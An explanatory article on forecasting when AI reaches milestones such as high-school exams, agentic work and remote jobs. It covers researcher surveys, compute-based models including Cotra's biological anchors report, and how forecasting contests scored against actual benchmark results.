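# Forecasting when AI will reach high-school level, work as an agent and do remote jobs

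## What a timeline forecast contains

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. These estimates come from surveys of researchers, from forecasting websites and from calculations about computing power. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that estimates from all three sources had moved towards earlier dates over about five years, and that much of the remaining disagreement comes from forecasters having different events in mind.

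### Milestones

The easiest milestone to check is an exam that a high-school student can pass. The forecaster names the test, the mark and the conditions, and anyone can look up later whether a system has passed. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reached this milestone early. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a review of the evidence by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could already beat most high-schoolers at college entrance exams.

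Most work takes longer than an exam question, so it calls for an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a terminal (the window in which programmers type commands). Ordinary software around the model, called scaffolding, gives it the goal, carries out each action it writes down, returns the result and prompts it for the next action, until the model finishes the task or abandons it. Small error rates compound over many steps, so an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot repair its mistakes will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. A milestone for agents therefore needs to specify a task length and a success rate, such as completing a week of a programmer's work 50% of the time.

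A remote job involves doing many such tasks and learning about colleagues, clients and priorities along the way. Forecasters use the term "drop-in remote worker" for an agent that could replace a remote employee with little change to how the employer works. 80,000 Hours has a looser version, a "digital worker" that can do most of the virtual jobs people do, and expects it by the early 2030s if trends hold. The date can change a lot depending on how many jobs count as "most" and whether the AI must also cost less than the employee.

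Just how large is clear from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023, the biggest up to then. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked some respondents when unaided machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation. For every task, the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. For every occupation it reached 50% in 2116. (The 10% years were closer together, 2027 and 2037.)

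The two forecasts are 69 years apart, though they describe almost the same event, since a machine that beats people at every task ought to be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap, as they told respondents to both questions to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Some respondents may have considered adoption anyway when answering the occupations question, or may have taken physical work into account only for that question. It also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, which may have shifted people's expectations. If any of this is right, part of the gap comes from how the questions were asked rather than from beliefs about AI, and either year on its own is weak evidence of what researchers believe.

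The effect is smaller on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, but it is still about three years. In July 2026, the median forecast there was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first "general" one.

A forecast should date adoption separately from capability. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it spreads into ordinary products and when it measurably changes productivity or employment. After the first factories adopted electricity, American manufacturing took two to four decades to show gains across the sector, although software can spread much faster than wiring. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects little effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right.

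### Dates as probabilities

Once the milestone is defined, a careful forecaster spreads probability over many possible dates. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates by which the forecaster thinks it is 10% and 90% likely to have happened, so there is a 10% chance that it happens after the 90th percentile or never.

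Grace and colleagues built each respondent's distribution from three points. They either fixed the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for years, or fixed the years (usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead) and asked for probabilities. They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The 50% date for the every-task milestone was 17 years away when respondents gave years, but 34 years away when they gave probabilities. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave both equal weight.

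Most of these distributions stretch further toward late dates than early ones, because a future event cannot arrive before today but can take centuries. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put the 10th percentile for the full automation of coding at mid-2027, the median at mid-2032 and the 90th percentile at 2085. The median is five years after the 10th percentile but more than fifty years before the 90th. Someone who heard only "mid-2032" would probably picture a few years either way, and would miss that Lifland, writing in December 2025, saw a one-in-ten chance of the event within about eighteen months and a one-in-ten chance that it would take some sixty years or more. They might also call the forecast a failure if the event had not happened by 2035, even though Lifland had given it a 50% chance of coming after mid-2032.

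A few very distant answers shift the mean of a set of forecasts far more than the median. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) let experts choose any year up to 5000, or "never", for human-level machine intelligence. In one group, the median year given for a 50% chance was 2040, while these distant answers pulled the mean to 2073.

A probability also depends on what the forecaster assumes. Some forecasts concern what will actually happen, so they have to allow for wars, recessions, new laws or an agreement among companies to go slower. Others are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone is 50% likely by 2030 without a slowdown, and sees a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay the milestone past 2030. With the same view of the technology, the forecaster's unconditional probability is 0.8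 × 0.5 = 40%, and the unconditional median falls after 2030.

A forecast's conditions are easy to overlook. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption" in their question about AI doing every task, but not in the one about AI doing every occupation. A conditional forecast is hard to score if its condition fails. But it is often more useful than an unconditional one to someone deciding whether to slow AI development, and Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how the dates change under different policies.

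### Computing power and efficiency

Many forecasts start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, because models have tended to improve fairly steadily as developers train them with more of it. For a language model, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of word fragments in the training text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) also uses this rule. A model with 100 billion parameters and two trillion word fragments of training text would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

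Algorithmic efficiency is higher when less training compute is needed to reach a given level of performance. If a new method reaches the same result with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. For *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained a series of newer image-recognition networks until each matched the performance of AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, and counted the operations each one needed. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet had.

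Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. It measures how much compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with that year's methods. Hernandez and Brown estimated that between 2012 and 2018 the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and algorithmic efficiency grew 25-fold, so effective compute grew 7.5-million-fold.

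For a smaller example, suppose that compute and efficiency each triple in a year. Effective compute then grows ninefold. Forecasters usually count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because multiplication then turns into addition: each tripling is worth about 0.48 orders of magnitude, and the two together about 0.95. (Actual growth in training compute has been faster, about fivefold a year since 2020 according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks such figures.)

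Treating efficiency as a single multiplier is a simplification, possibly a serious one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and about 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Some of the apparently steady gains from new inventions may therefore come from running one good design at ever larger scale. In that case, efficiency would improve more slowly if compute stopped growing, and a forecaster could not project the two separately. However, the experiments were tiny by current standards, and better training data probably also explains a good part of the measured gains.

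With a quantity that grows at a steady rate, getting from the present to a target takes one line:

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings that remain. Ninefold growth a year is about 3.2 doublings, or one every 3.8 months. At that rate, a milestone that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute is about ten doublings away, or about 38 months.

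The formula is much more sensitive to the doubling time than to the requirement. If the true requirement is ten times higher than the forecaster thought, the date slips by only 3.3 doublings, or a little over a year. If the doubling time is twice as long, the wait doubles to more than six years. The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. Forecasters dispute this, because progress could slow if money and chips run short, or accelerate if AI begins to speed up its own development.

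### Benchmarks and a common scale

Forecasters use effective compute to describe what goes into a model and benchmarks to measure what it can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020. By 2024 several models scored above 86%, close to the roughly 90% that human experts reach. A benchmark with scores that high is saturated, meaning it has little room left to distinguish a good model from a better one. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. Even before then, scores can mislead if test questions leak into the training data or developers tune their models to the test.

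The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round saturation by joining many benchmarks, 41 of them in Epoch AI's *Overview*, into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the approach, which resembles one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Every model gets a capability C, and every benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

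score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML, which has a gentler slope, and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

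A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to find the values that best reproduce the known scores. Some models have been tested on both an old, easy benchmark and a newer, harder one, and their results show how far apart the two are in difficulty. This makes it possible to put a model from 2020 and one from 2026 on the same scale even if they share no benchmarks. Only the difference between C and D enters the formula, so adding ten to every C and D would not change the predicted scores. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

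Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge that no single number captures everything a model can do. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* goes further and compares ECI to IQ, where modelling assumptions set the size of each step. On this view, a rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same gain in ability as a rise from 150 to 160.

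That objection is fair, though it matters little for ranking models and more for extending the ECI trend in a straight line. The spacing also has some outside support. In the Rosetta Stone analysis, capability scores accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the length of tasks that models could complete, which another group had measured separately.

### Four ways to reach a date

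Compute-requirement models estimate how much effective compute a milestone needs and project when a developer will have that much. Trend extrapolation projects when a measured quantity, such as a benchmark score, will reach the level that represents the milestone. Models of automated research add a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, so the growth rates themselves change. Forecasts based on human judgement, whether from a survey, a forecasting site or one person's considered view, can reflect evidence that no formula includes, but they can also change with the wording of the question, as Grace and colleagues found.

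In practice, forecasters combine models with judgement. Lifland started with a model's estimate of late 2030, then used judgement to move the median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

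## Estimating the computing power needed: the biological anchors report of 2020

Decades before the first language models, forecasters used the human brain to predict when human-level AI would arrive. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations a brain performs each second and predicted that computers would catch up in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, each used similar reasoning to predict the late 2020s. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes the track record of this approach as surprisingly good.

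These early forecasts concerned the computing power needed to run something like a brain. But a developer must first train the system, which takes far more computing power. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) instead modeled the computing power needed for training. Ajeya Cotra wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. When she released it in a post called *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many of the inputs were still rough.

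### Transformative AI and the brain's computation

The milestone is transformative AI. In an AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra described it as a single model that people copy widely, with an effect like that of the industrial revolution. In the report, this means the world economy growing roughly 30% a year instead of 3%, which would double it in under three years. A model could do this by taking over a wide range of jobs, or by speeding up research so much that other inventions follow within a couple of years. Cotra thought either would require a model that learns unfamiliar work about as efficiently as a person does.

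She pictured a system that could do almost everything remote workers do, so the milestone is close to the drop-in remote worker. But the test is economic growth, which could lag years behind the capability.

A human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between nerve cells), and each carries a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. Cotra's central estimate for matching the brain's work was about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She multiplied this by ten because she expected the designs of 2020 to be less efficient than the brain. Her transformative model would therefore use about 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the amount of thinking a person does in one second. At the usual ratio of operations to parameters, such a network would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, over a thousand times as many as GPT-3.

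### From the brain to a training requirement

Cotra gave most weight to three anchors that treat the transformative model as a very large neural network of the ordinary kind. For these,

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples the network needs. Cotra estimated from trends in existing networks that α is about 0.8 and K is about 1,700, so a network with twice the parameters needs about 74% more examples.

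H is the "effective horizon length", the amount of subjective time in each example. It depends on how long the model has to act before its developers can tell whether a change has improved it. A language model gets feedback on every word it predicts, while a model learning to run a company might get none for months. Cotra's short horizon runs from one second to about 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds. The median is 8.8 hours for the medium horizon and about a year for the long horizon.

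For the medium horizon, training a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters takes about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples. Each example lasts about 32,000 subjective seconds, and each second requires 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the total is about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra combined whole probability distributions instead of single central values, and her median was lower, at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

The case for a long horizon starts from how quickly people learn. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet GPT-3 was much less useful than a person in almost any job involving language. Cotra doubted that researchers could write a learning algorithm as efficient as a human's. She thought they would probably have to train a model to learn efficiently, with each training example being a whole episode of learning a skill. Natural selection produced this ability in animals whose generations each lasted months or years,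 so she took that as the default length of an episode.

Cotra also saw several ways to shorten the horizon length. Human raters can reward behaviour that tends to bring good results later, developers can chain short reasoning steps into long ones, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to longer tasks. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 beat strong players in games of about 20 minutes after training with a horizon of about two minutes. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, as changing it can move the estimated requirement from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.

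The lifetime anchor starts from the amount of computation a human brain performs while growing up. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, mainly because AI systems need far more experience than people do to learn the same thing. She still thought the result was implausibly low. DeepMind had used about 10²³ FLOP, costing around $1 million, to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft. If a little more were enough to transform the economy, some rich company would probably have done it already. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and gave less probability to those between 10²³ and 10²⁷, which raised the anchor's median to 10²⁸.

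For the genome anchor, Cotra kept her estimate of the brain's computation and a horizon of years but cut the parameters to 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution selected among compact genomes that build brains, so researchers might search among compact designs too. Cotra doubted it would be that easy, because training a model to learn new video games as quickly as a person would then have cost only two or three million dollars in 2020, and nobody had done it.

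The evolution anchor covers the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one was as simple as a nematode worm and performed 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
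| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | none given | 10% |

Cotra chose the weights by judgement. She thought the long-horizon anchor was a natural default that erred on the high side, and gave an 80% probability that it, or an anchor requiring less computing power, would be enough. She favoured the medium horizon because she thought some of the shortcuts would probably work.

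### When a developer could afford it

The computation needed for training falls as methods improve, and the amount a developer can buy grows as budgets rise and chips get cheaper. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists the rates Cotra used. The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. Spending would then double about every two years until it neared 1% of the largest national economy, which would grow by 3% a year. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and the computation needed for training would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

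The table below applies these rates to the medium-horizon anchor. In it, the requirement halves every 2.5 years, starting in 2020, and a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025. The spending cap starts from an American economy of $21 trillion in 2020.

| Year | Largest budget | FLOP per dollar | FLOP a developer can buy | FLOP required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 7.5 × 10³³ |
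| 2030 | $5.7 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 × 10³³ |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 4.7 × 10³² |
| 2040 | $181 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 4.6 × 10³⁰ | 1.2 × 10³² |
| 2045 | $440 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 4.5 × 10³¹ | 2.9 × 10³¹ |

The values in the last two columns cross in 2044. Budgets reach the cap in about 2042, and after that nearly all progress comes from cheaper chips and better methods.

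Cotra did the equivalent for her whole distribution of requirements. She assumed that nobody would build transformative AI this century if the true requirement was higher than the evolution anchor. The resulting chance that a developer could afford the training was about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, puts the 50% point at 2052. Cotra gave 2050 as her median. She did not model events that might halt AI research, such as a war or a ban, so her forecast is closer to a conditional forecast.

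### The 2022 revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median to 2040 and raised her probability by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

Her main reason was that she now thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could quickly produce AI able to do the rest of science. If human researchers would need another ten years to build an AI scientist, AI that made the field ten times as fast would cut that to one. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating them all. Coding also suits short-horizon training, since there is plenty of code to learn from and a program can be tested immediately. Cotra had not seen evidence that models could learn new skills as efficiently as people, but she had come to think that the first transformative systems might not need to.

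Another reason was that large companies could get nearly ten times as much computation per dollar in 2020 as she had assumed. Newer chips were about 2.5 times as powerful, big buyers paid about 40% of the rental price, and developers used 1.5 times as much of each chip's capacity. In the table above, a tenfold gain moves the crossing from 2044 to 2041. Two further reasons were that she expected profitable AI products to draw more money into research, and that deep learning had kept improving with scale when it could have stalled.

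DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, by contrast, implied a later date. It found that training data should grow in proportion to a network's parameters, whereas Cotra had assumed that data grows with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8. A brain-sized network would therefore need more data than she had thought. Some readers found it perverse that a discovery about how to train models with less computing power should delay the forecast. The delay arose because Cotra had fixed the size of the network by reference to the brain; if she had fixed a level of performance instead, the same discovery would have made the date earlier.

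### Adding feedback from research and the economy

In Cotra's original calculation, methods improve at the same pace whether or not AI helps with the research. Tom Davidson's 2023 model dropped this assumption. He kept her approach to the training requirement but divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. He estimated how much additional effective compute it takes to go from automating the first 20% of the tasks to automating 100%.

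As AI takes over tasks between those two points, total research effort rises. The model calculates how much this effort improves software, using an equation from growth economics in which each improvement takes more research than the last. Better software raises effective compute, which automates more tasks, and the cycle repeats.

To see why full automation matters so much, suppose that every research task is essential, automated tasks take no time, and people move freely to the tasks that remain. Automating 20% of the work then makes research 1.25 times as fast, automating half doubles the speed, and automating 90% raises it tenfold. Real research would speed up less, because experiments also need computing power, which AI workers cannot create by thinking faster.

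With Davidson's settings, the model gave a date of about 2040 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives the date as 2043. Compute and algorithmic efficiency then both grew faster than Davidson had expected. When John Crox put newer figures from Epoch AI into the model in 2025, the date moved to 2030. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* likewise reports medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with updated inputs.

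Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) added a model of the wider economy. One part converts spending on chips, data centres and research into effective compute. Another converts effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers". The last part calculates economic output, some of which is reinvested in AI. Investment therefore depends on what AI earns, whereas Cotra assumed it would follow a set path. Building chip factories and data centres too quickly raises their cost, which prevents immediate runaway growth.

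At its median settings, the model gives a date of 2034 for AGI. That date assumes that an all-seeing planner sets investment to maximise everyone's consumption over time. Epoch AI notes that uncertainty about returns would probably reduce investment and slow automation, and users can switch on an option that accounts for this uncertainty. The model also leaves out shortages of training data and treats the economy as a fixed list of tasks, although new kinds of work may appear as AI takes over old ones.

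### Whether the brain is a useful guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method because he distrusted the anchors and expected researchers to find new approaches that would make the calculation irrelevant. Similarly, a forecaster in 1900 could not have predicted when the aeroplane would arrive by extrapolating from existing machines. He thought a better anchor for training would lie between evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and childhood, in which a capable learner gets as much as it can from each experience. New methods would move AI towards the childhood end and so reduce the computing power it needs.

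Some readers of Cotra's 2022 update used the Chinchilla result to make a narrower objection. They argued that an animal cannot easily double the data it learns from, because it would have to live twice as long or take in information twice as fast, so evolution may have compensated with a bigger brain. If so, a developer with plenty of data could reach the same ability with a much smaller network. One commenter replied that the total computation, size multiplied by training time, matters more than either alone, and that a larger network learns faster from new data. This reply supports the lifetime and evolution anchors, which set a total directly, more than the neural-network anchors, which base the network's size on the brain.

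Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but his *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defended the report as a way of putting limits on the date. If training with as much computation as all of evolution would be enough to produce human-level AI, and developers will be able to afford that within a century or so, confident claims that it is centuries away need other support.

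But the upper limit is less firm than it looks. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that evolution needed an environment as well as brains, and that simulating a rich enough one could take far more computation than storing text or running a simple video game. Cotra answered doubts about the upper limit by arguing that researchers can improve on natural selection, using smaller populations and clearer tests of ability. By her estimate, AlphaStar's entire training took less computation than one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar was far more capable than the first animals with neurons. She still gave a 10% chance that even the evolution anchor was too low, and thought 25% was defensible.

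### A wide range of requirements and fixed rates of growth

The medians of the six anchors span 13 orders of magnitude, and the combined distribution spans more than 20. The economist David Roodman, in a review linked from *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, criticised the "ecumenical" mixing of such different hypotheses. A weighted mixture can produce a reasonable-looking median even if most of its parts are wrong. In this case the mixing had little effect on the forecast date because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. According to Astral Codex Ten, the date barely changes if only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days is kept.

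The assumed growth rates affected the forecast more than the computing requirement did. Barnett's *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) pointed out that Cotra had estimated the requirement carefully but used single guesses for prices, efficiency and spending. Treating those guesses as certain makes the final range of dates too narrow and hides which guess matters most. In the worked example, a requirement 100 times lower brings the crossing forward only six years, to 2038. If efficiency triples every year, with nothing else changed, the crossing comes in 2032.

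Using other forecasters' estimates would not have reliably fixed the problem. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included 80 superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model and got a median of about 2090, mostly because they expected spending to double only every 8.4 years. They also expected the largest training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, a figure that developers had passed by 2023. They were closer than Cotra on efficiency, expecting the computing power needed for a given result to halve every 1.6 years, though their question covered only image recognition.

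### The forecast against the record

World economic growth has not risen tenfold, so nobody has reached the milestone, and the median forecast of 2050 has not yet been proved wrong. The inputs are easier to judge. Cotra's estimates for spending and chip prices were close, but her estimate for algorithmic efficiency, a gain of about 30% a year, was far too low. She had started from the 16-month doubling time that Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition, then lengthened it because progress on a narrow benchmark might not carry over to a transformative model. The gain was threefold a year according to the Epoch AI figures in the 2026 retrospective.

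It was reasonable to guess that progress would be slower on a broad task, but matching AlexNet's performance was an old and fairly easy target, and researchers at the frontier had more left to improve. Cotra said she had spent less time on efficiency than on any other major part of the model.

In total, the retrospective compares expected growth in effective compute of 3.6 times a year with actual growth of 10.7 times. Over five years that is the difference between 600-fold and 140,000-fold. (The higher figure includes growth in physical compute of only 3.6 times a year, slower than in Epoch AI's more recent data, perhaps because it draws partly on projections.)

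These numbers also give a rough idea of where AI stands on Cotra's scale. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since then, the largest training runs of late 2026 are equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP at 2020 efficiency. That is well past the lifetime median and about a twentieth of the short-horizon median. At the same pace, developers would reach the medium-horizon median in 2031, close to the date from Davidson's updated model. Treating all efficiency gains as one multiplier could easily put the compute estimate off by an order of magnitude, which is about a year of growth at this pace.

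The record is weaker evidence about the horizon length. Alexander argues that the short horizon is already ruled out, because AI systems can do tasks that take people hours and have not transformed the economy. But Cotra's horizon is the time before a model gets feedback in training, which may be much shorter than the tasks it can do afterwards. She had expected some skills to carry over from short tasks to long ones, so success on long tasks could be evidence that more skills carry over from short-horizon training than she thought.

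The break with current methods that Yudkowsky expected has not come either. Developers built today's systems largely by scaling and improving the kind of network Cotra had in mind, although since 2024 they have also gained a lot by letting models reason for longer before answering. Yudkowsky was closer on the date. He had argued that 2050 was too late because either deep learning would succeed sooner or researchers would find something better in the meantime, and the former now looks more likely.

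Cotra's method therefore held up much better than her predicted date. With measured growth rates, her method points to around 2030 for the necessary training compute. In her original model, dates that early had a probability below 10%. Transformative AI as she defined it could still come much later. The superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, but a year of economic growth above 15% only a 3.75% chance.

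## Predicting high-school exam and mathematics scores

Forecasts of exam results are much quicker to score than forecasts of transformative AI, which could take decades. AI systems have now passed the main tests that forecasters considered in 2021 and 2022.

### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a website that pays people for accurate forecasts. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would achieve on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks resemble school exams. MATH contains problems from high-school mathematics competitions and gives no answer options. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions that range from high-school to professional level.

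Each forecaster gave a probability distribution for every score. The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark, or about $20 per person for each year's question. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* reused the contest's rules. It counted any published score, even from a model the public could not use, but excluded models trained specifically on MMLU data.

The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters' median predictions were 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, with a range of about 40% to 60% for 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected such high scores. He thought most people would score below 50% on MATH, and someone had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was far too hard for models.

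| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Actual score | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

The MATH score came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. It wrote out its reasoning step by step, made many attempts at each problem and gave the most common answer. Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. If Google had published it a day later, the best score for 2022 would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have been slightly too optimistic. Their forecast for 2025 would still have been far too low, because Minerva had nearly reached it three years early.

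Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a bad job. The prizes were small, and Hypermind limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But he had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score with no such limit, and Minerva's score in 2022 was already around the group's 75th percentile for 2026. Eli Lifland, who took part in the contest and disliked the interface, thought 50.3% would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt himself had expected slower progress than the contest's forecasters did, and he suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse.

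Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for 2023. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) reported that the actual scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did, and Hypermind's forecasters did worst. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already have given 74.2%.

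Steinhardt also checked whether his reasoning had been right. He attributed about 11 points of the gain on MATH to GPT-4 being larger and better trained than Minerva, and 8 points to fine-tuning it on step-by-step solutions. He had listed most of these sources of improvement in advance, but had forgotten that newer models would also be trained on more data. His two good forecasts suggest that forecasting became easier once there was a recent result to start from, though he acknowledged that two forecasts are not much of a record.

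By 2025 the best models scored above 97% on a 500-problem sample of MATH.

### The 2022 tournament and the Olympiad

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the source of the superforecasters' answers in the previous section, had questions on the same two benchmarks. It ran for four months and also included 89 experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants forecast in four stages and had incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that improved others' forecasts.

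Many superforecasters seem to have overlooked Minerva at first. Steinhardt pointed out that in the opening stage, their 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 was only 55%. They later raised their forecasts, and one participant cited Steinhardt's first-year results as a warning against underestimating progress.

Forecasters in the tournament also predicted when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students that is much harder than MATH. Each country sends its best students, who have two days to write full proofs for six problems worth seven points each. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 in July 2025, enough for gold. The median superforecaster had expected this in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

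The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but still put all four below 50%. The Olympiad result also surprised other people who followed AI closely. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* records that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had given gold by 2025 less than an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky more than 16%. The result favours Yudkowsky's view of AI progress by a factor of at least two, which is fairly modest evidence.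 On Metaculus, the Minerva result had shortened the expected wait for gold from about ten years to about seven, but the actual wait was three.

Experts did better than superforecasters on AI, but when the institute scored the tournament's 38 questions with known outcomes, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Some of the experts' advantage on AI may therefore reflect a general tendency to expect fast technological progress.

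Individual forecasters in both groups beat educated members of the public by a wide margin. They did not beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and another extending the existing trend. The formulas were hard to beat because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of many people's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but not enough to beat the trend formula.

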